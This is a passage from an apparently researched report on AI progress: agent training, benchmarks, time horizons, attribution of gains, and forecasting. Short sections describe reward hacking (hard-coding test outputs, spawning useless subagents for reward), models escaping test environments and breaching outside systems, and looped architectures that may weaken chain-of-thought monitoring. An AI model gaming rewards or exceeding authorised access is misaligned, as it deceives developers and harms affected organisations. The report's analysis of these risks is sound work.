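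The second difficulty is the length of the context, because every tool output stays in it unless the harness removes it. Fifty actions that each return 4,000 tokens fill 200,000 tokens. This affected the design of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 with 64 attention heads instead of DeepSeek-V3's 128. In Moonshot's experiments, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2% but increased the compute needed to process 128,000 tokens by 83%.

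Runs also take time, and processors sit idle while waiting for a tool to respond. Moonshot kept them busy by running many tasks at once, on a system that could support more than 10,000 containers. When a few runs took much longer than the rest, it paused them and resumed them in the next round of training. Logs in *WildClawBench* (2026) show how much runs can vary. A later version of the model, Kimi K2.5, made 44 tool calls in about 13 minutes to get an image model working and earned full marks. On another task, it made 117 calls in 15 minutes and scored zero.

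The third difficulty is that an agent can earn the reward without doing the job. It could, for example, write code that recognises the inputs used in the tests and returns the expected outputs. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) documents a different case. Moonshot wanted the model to split large tasks among subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task in parallel. Early in training the main agent tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. The agent could then collect this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work in a meaningful way. Moonshot's full reward was

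$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards creating subagents, the second rewards subtasks that the subagents finish, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually lowered $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end only the result counted. It also limited the length of the slowest parallel branch rather than the total number of steps. Ten subagents that each take 20 steps in parallel count as 20 steps, so extra subagents help only if they make the whole task faster.

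Moonshot kept the subagents' parameters fixed during this training. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did, so training them together with the main agent would have made it even harder to assign credit. On searches for many separate facts, the parallel system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and took as little as a quarter of the time.

### Where the tasks come from

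A mathematics question needs only a known answer, but an agent needs a working environment. Developers therefore had to find ways to produce environments in large numbers. Moonshot's method for Kimi K2 is one of the best documented:

1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent more than 20,000 others, for fields such as financial trading and robot control.
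2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools.
3. It wrote tasks for each agent, each with a list of criteria for success.
4. Language models played the users, and a simulator played the tools. The simulator kept track of the effects of earlier calls and sometimes returned errors or partial results.
5. Another model judged each run against the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

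Kimi K2 first learned to imitate these runs. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, including software issues with real code and tests. The simulator is flexible and cheap to run, but a model could learn habits that work only in simulation, so Moonshot used real environments for programming.

Later open reports describe similar methods for software. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting GitHub changes that fixed an issue and building a container for each. A second agent then removes tasks with ambiguous descriptions or tests that don't match them. This check matters because careless construction produces environments that never run the intended tests, as the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns. *GLM-5* (2026) extends the approach to making slides, where a program renders each slide and checks its layout. *K2-Horizon* (2026)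 describes using reinforcement learning to train separate experts for search, office work, tool use and other skills, then merging their parameters into one 375-billion-parameter model. Its developers also released the training data and code, which is rare for open-weight models.

Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 suggest that models don't automatically benefit from tools. Moonshot compared two ways of solving the real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model either wrote a single fix without running any tests or worked as an agent that could run commands and edit files.

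| Model | Single fix (%) | As an agent (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4 | 34.4 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 36.6 | 38.8 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | +13.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0 | 72.5 | +19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7 | +22.5 |

Qwen3 scored lower as an agent than with a single fix, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 22 points higher. Agent training most likely explains the difference, but the developers of the closed models didn't publish how they trained them. The Claude scores in the third column also come from Anthropic's own tests, which may have used a more suitable harness.

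### The systems of 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It was slow and unreliable, and solved only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Two products released in February 2025 were more practical. OpenAI's Deep Research, based on a version of o3, searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report with references. Anthropic's Claude Code let a model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on their computer.

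OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had expected a breakthrough and found only an incremental improvement, according to Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November. Google launched its model with Antigravity, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* as a platform for developing software with agents.

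In early April 2026, Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to its next large advance, Claude Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that two successors followed, Mythos 5 for restricted use and Fable 5, which has additional safeguards, for the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

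By then, agents had repeatedly gone beyond what they were authorised to do. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press.

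The releases nevertheless continued. TecAdmin (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor and two rivals:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2, %) | 56.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 69.9 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench, %) | 31.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 51.4 |
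| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science, %) | 52.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 74.6 |
| Computer use (part of OSWorld 2.1, %) | 83.5 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 89.3 |
| Remote Labor Index (%) | 17.9 | 20.8 | – | 41.3 |

The developer reported these figures itself, but Fable 5.2 also ranks first on an outside index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

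OpenAI emphasised cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Mynavi News adds that this comparison excludes nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model. Costs are easier to compare between OpenAI's own models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24.

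Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. However, the time an agent spends on a task is a poor measure of the task's difficulty, because a slow agent can spend a day on a small job.

### Time horizons

METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records their times. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

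$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon and $\beta = 0.6$ should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 12 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

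| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected an error in its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the doubling time was 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

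GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier, but someone who asks a chatbot short questions would have had little chance to notice the difference. This may help explain GPT-5's mixed reception.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of those tasks are long enough. The value for Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound, and the series can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after that. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can take over any job that takes a person two working days. The model still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while real work often depends on unwritten knowledge and other people.

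### A worn-out benchmark

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding agents in 2025. It has 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and a model resolves an issue if its code makes the failing tests for that issue pass without breaking tests that already passed. Anthropic reported 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests checked for details that the issue did not mention, so a model could pass them only by luck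 or by having seen the original fix. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Score differences between the top models are therefore weak evidence of which one is the better programmer. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The earlier rise is still informative. Faulty tests can't explain a gain of more than 30 points. Leaked solutions may have inflated it, but models also improved greatly on METR's tasks.

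### The same model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the day of its release. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A plausible explanation is that a long game produces more text than a model can use well at once, so it matters what the harness keeps, but these two scores alone don't show which feature made the difference.

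OpenAI advertises the higher score in *GPT-6 Astra*. It fairly measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's own harness, but ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models. That lower score is still twice Claude Opus 5's, so the harness accounts for only part of the progress since July.

Testing models in a shared harness introduces its own bias. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that companies usually train a model with one main harness in mind and design that harness around the model's strengths. Tests that use a neutral harness may therefore underestimate the performance customers get. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes the same problem from the developer's side, listing overfitting to one harness among the main difficulties of agent training. An agent score is now meaningful only when reported with the harness used.

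### Recurrent depth in Astra

Astra may also differ from earlier models in its architecture. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, each token passes through some of the layers several times, rather than once, before the model produces its output. Suppose a network has 8 initial layers, a block of 16 that it runs four times, and 8 final layers. A token then goes through

$$8 + 4 \times 16 + 8 = 80$$

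layers of calculation, although the model stores the parameters of only 32. Each repetition costs as much computation as a new layer would, so the savings come from storing fewer parameters or from writing fewer reasoning tokens.

The model could be harder to supervise if it writes fewer tokens, because people can read a chain of thought but can't directly read the vectors that pass through repeated layers.

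Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra. According to Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, OpenAI researchers called the report alarmist and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised more details later. OpenAI thus acknowledged some use of the method but did not say at the time which layers Astra repeats, how often, or how much this improved the model. Nearly a week after the release, Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors".

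Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Pachocki replied that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that do not depend on such architectural changes.

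## How much of each jump came from compute, data, architecture and post-training?

More compute accounts for most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Chinchilla beat Gopher mainly because DeepMind split a similar amount of compute better between parameters and training text, and post-training turned existing models into InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1. These cases are fairly clear because the developers held most other things fixed. Over the whole period, better methods and data greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but estimates of the reduction range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Too little is public about closed models since GPT-4 to divide their gains by cause.

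### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of improvement by estimating how much extra training compute would raise performance by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If a model trained with compute $C$ and a new method performs as well as a model trained with compute $C'$ without it, the gain is $C'/C$. Suppose a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP answers 60% of a test correctly, and a better optimizer raises that to 65%. If the old optimizer would need $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to reach 65%, the new one has a gain of 5.

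This puts an optimizer and a dataset on the same scale, but it doesn't make past progress easy to divide. Compute, data and methods all improved over the same years, so a comparison of old and new models can't easily tell them apart. They also affect one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability depends on the quality of algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ like this:

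$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $A$ and $T$ both rise from 1 to 100, so capability rises from 1 to 10,000. If compute grows first, it raises capability to 100, and better algorithms then raise it to 10,000. If algorithms improve first, capability stays at 1, and compute then gets credit for the whole rise. One way to divide the credit is to average over both orders, which gives the Shapley value. On a logarithmic scale, compute then gets 75% of the credit and algorithms 25%. But this split is only a convention, since neither input alone would have brought capability close to 10,000.

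### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. They adapted Chinchilla's loss formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time in years, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which better methods raise the effective values of the parameter count $N$ and the data $D$. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when projected from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew more over the same years, by about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley method to attribute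 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to better methods.

The 22,000-fold figure is a projection, and no comparison in the study's data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The study's method also can't separate the effect of better training text from the effect of algorithms that learn more from the same text.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that the calculation can confuse the effects of scale with those of better methods. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. But some have better methods, and developers decide how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. One symptom of the problem is that the fit gave about 0.04 for $\beta$, the exponent that measures how much additional data helps, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37.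 When the effect of scale is underestimated, more of the improvement is attributed to the passage of time.

Dividing one exponent by the other suggests that the yearly rate is nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole trend would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill called the factor of nine very much a first pass, and his simulations showed that the estimated rate could be too low or too high. A true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when developers with better methods used more data, and as 93% when they used less.

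### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls what changes. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older alternative:

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
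| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was only 7.9. For the changes made since 2017 alone, multiplication predicts 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

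A gain of 7.9 is more than Whitfill's rough correction would leave, but it is nowhere near 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some methods save more in larger models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured how the reducible loss fell with compute $C$. It fell as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and as $C^{-0.089}$ for transformers of an early design. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

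$$C^{0.089/0.067} \approx C^{1.33}$$

The transformer's advantage grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.33}$, so ten times the compute roughly doubles it. The small changes since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

Extended to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute level that the paper assigns to 2023, the total gain over LSTMs is about 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with transformers scaled as Kaplan advised supplies a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data supplies 3.7. The other 2.6 comes from the smaller changes and from mixture-of-experts designs, whose gain of 2 is an estimate from other papers. Efficiency gains multiply, but their logarithms add, so logarithms give each cause a share of the total:

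| Cause | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two causes make up $(2.55 + 0.57)/3.53 = 88\%$ of the total. Their effect grows with scale, so much of what looked like a steady series of inventions may have been two ideas having more effect as compute increased.

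The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. As mixture-of-experts transformers of a fixed design are scaled up, they appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. Every GPT model was already a transformer, so the factor of 352 explains none of the jumps between them. By these estimates, a transformer scaled as Kaplan advised could have become only about ten times more efficient by 2023, apart from gains from better data.

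The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, fewer than even GPT-1, and the projection extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. The total gain would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning. The two main causes supplied most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

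### Better data or better algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what researchers had been calling algorithmic progress. He thought that developers had largely scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, and that real changes in algorithms had only recently begun to contribute more.

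In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model-building recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text raised efficiency 12.0-fold, while switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, raised it 3.7-fold. Making both changes raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

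This is the best evidence that data matters more than architecture for small models, but it may not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so unhelpful text harms it more. Most of the tests are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favours some collections. The Pile, which includes patents, code and medical papers, did much worse on them than the older collection of pages linked from Reddit. Gundlach and colleagues cite other experiments, with at least ten times as much compute, in which most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one.

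Patel and Han also caution against dismissing work on models, because its main benefit may have been to make large training runs possible. Changes that keep training stable or let a model fit into memory may save little compute in a small experiment.

### How fast is the total improving?

Ho and colleagues used the benchmark index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for a newer estimate in December 2025. They first looked at Llama models of different sizes from the same generation, which share data and methods, to see how much compute alone raises capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 units a year that compute didn't explain, so the yearly gain was

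$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on which models are used to estimate the slope. The first Llama generation gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. The calculation also assumes that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's results contradict.

| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
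|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Open recipes and text, in very small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known pretraining methods, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 2.7 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) | Benchmark scores of frontier models |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure measures how fast the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers already know the level is achievable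 and can learn from the models that reached it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of algorithmic progress, all three- to fourfold a year, agree only by coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one, so they may not support one another.

### What post-training is worth

Most of these estimates barely capture post-training. Davidson and colleagues converted published results for methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, tool use and fine-tuning into compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. Most methods had gains above 5 on the benchmarks they were meant to improve, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, but some methods greatly increased the compute needed to run the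 model. For example, using a trained checker to choose the best of 100 solutions gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark but took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

These gains apply to particular tests, and a gain can be large partly because extra compute hardly helps with the task. If ten times the compute raises a score by only one point, a method that adds 3.6 points is equivalent to using about 4,000 times the compute.

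For reasoning models, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a roughly ninefold gain for o1 over GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on and off, suggests that training and longer answers contributed about equally, which would be a factor of about 3.2 each in a tenfold gain. Roughly 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit.

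### Jumps with one input held nearly fixed

| Jump | Nearly fixed | Changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Architecture, training task | Parameters, amount and sources of text | Compute |
| Gopher to Chinchilla | Compute, most of the design | Balance of parameters and tokens | More text per parameter |
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Pretrained model | Demonstrations and RLHF | Post-training |
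| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Pretrained model | Reinforcement learning, length of answers | Post-training and longer reasoning |

The 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues covers the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 only indirectly, because it compares GPT-3 with an early transformer from 2018. It attributes 93% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 7% to more efficient use of them. This split relies on the formula that Whitfill criticised. OpenAI also trained eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, and the larger ones did better on most tests, which is stronger evidence that model size mattered. The contribution of better-filtered text is unknown because OpenAI did not publish a model of GPT-3's size trained on GPT-2's data.

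Gopher and Chinchilla provide a cleaner test. According to Chinchilla's published loss formula, a model with a good balance of size and training data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Gopher used $5.0 \times 10^{23}$, 3.9 times as much. The corrected formula lowers that ratio to 2.0. Other changes to Chinchilla's training also helped, so the balance doesn't explain all of its lead over Gopher.

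Rebalancing also saves more compute at larger scales. For a developer who followed Kaplan's advice exactly, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.0 (no saving) at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 1.8 at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Small experiments would therefore hardly have shown that the advice wasted compute.

Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters. Both models had seen 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so by this measure post-training was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of at least roughly 135. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language tests, but found no gain on many others.

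R1-Zero is the clearest example of how much post-training contributed to the jump to reasoning models, because DeepSeek made it by applying only reinforcement learning to V3's base model. This took about 4% as much computing time as pretraining. As with o1, some of the gain in contest mathematics came from much longer answers.

Comparing the finished V3 with the finished R1 is less informative because, as Epoch AI notes, V3 had already learned from an earlier R1 model and R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning. There is also no reliable estimate of the compute-equivalent gain for this jump, because too few DeepSeek models have suitable data to show how their scores rise with pretraining compute alone.

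OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. That figure combines the effects of data, architecture and post-training, which the comparison doesn't separate.

### Closed models since GPT-4

A similar analysis of GPT-4 or its closed successors would need the model's size, its training data, the compute used in each stage and the base model's scores. Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these, so outsiders work with rough totals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's effective training compute, which counts both more compute and better algorithms, at 100,000 to a million times GPT-2's. For post-training, it relies on an informal estimate by Anthropic of a further threefold gain a year.

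The estimates of gains from reasoning training compare each reasoning model with the model it was presumably built on, and these pairings are partly guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that o3 was based on GPT-4o, but thought it could well have been GPT-4.1. It also assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If a reasoning model had a better base than assumed, some of the gain credited to reasoning training came from pretraining.

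Distillation makes it even harder to attribute gains to each source. A small model that learned from a large one looks extremely efficient because its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one.

Public evidence can sometimes rule out an explanation for a jump. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI believes, more training compute can't explain GPT-5's higher benchmark scores. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, better data or a better base model.

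## Which jumps did forecasters see coming?

Most forecasters who recorded their expectations in advance underestimated language models, especially in mathematics. They did better when they could extend a steady trend by a year. Heads of AI companies and some well-known scenarios overestimated progress. Hardly anyone expected so many people to use ChatGPT, which was a larger surprise than any technical advance.

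### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems Steinhardt's group had just released. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

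*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Models also improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in video, but more slowly than expected at classifying deliberately altered images.

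Google's Minerva set the MATH record on the day the forecasting question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high. Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. It wrote out many chains of thought for each problem, and Google took the most common answer. The forecasters had seen only a few results from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither model had used chain-of-thought prompting on these problems.

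Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without this limit, and the score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

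The next year's forecasts were better. MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked his own forecasts and those of the public platform Metaculus highest. He also concluded that AI experts predict better when they must give formal probabilities than in casual conversation.

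### Olympiad gold

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they spent four months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but neither group changed the other's views much. They also answered short-term questions, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

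That happened in July 2025, when an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold that year. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit for each session, and that the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. In 2024 Google's systems had reached only silver, with 28 points. Those systems needed people to translate the problems into a formal language, and took two to three days of computation.

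OpenAI announced a gold-level result two days before Google. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its experimental reasoning model used no tools or internet access. Former medallists, rather than the contest's coordinators, graded its proofs. The model scored 35 points, the same as Google's, and Willison's later post on the Google result notes that both failed only on problem 6.

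The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
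| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

An event given a 2.3% chance can happen even if the forecast was sound. Four such events are harder to attribute to chance, although they all depended on progress in the same technology and so aren't independent tests. The participants expected far more progress in hydrogen production and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

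*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) also records a disagreement between two AI safety researchers about the Olympiad. Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%, though neither thought it likely. Readers later disagreed about whether the 2025 results met the bet's exact conditions, but the outcome clearly favours Yudkowsky.

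### Expectations after ChatGPT

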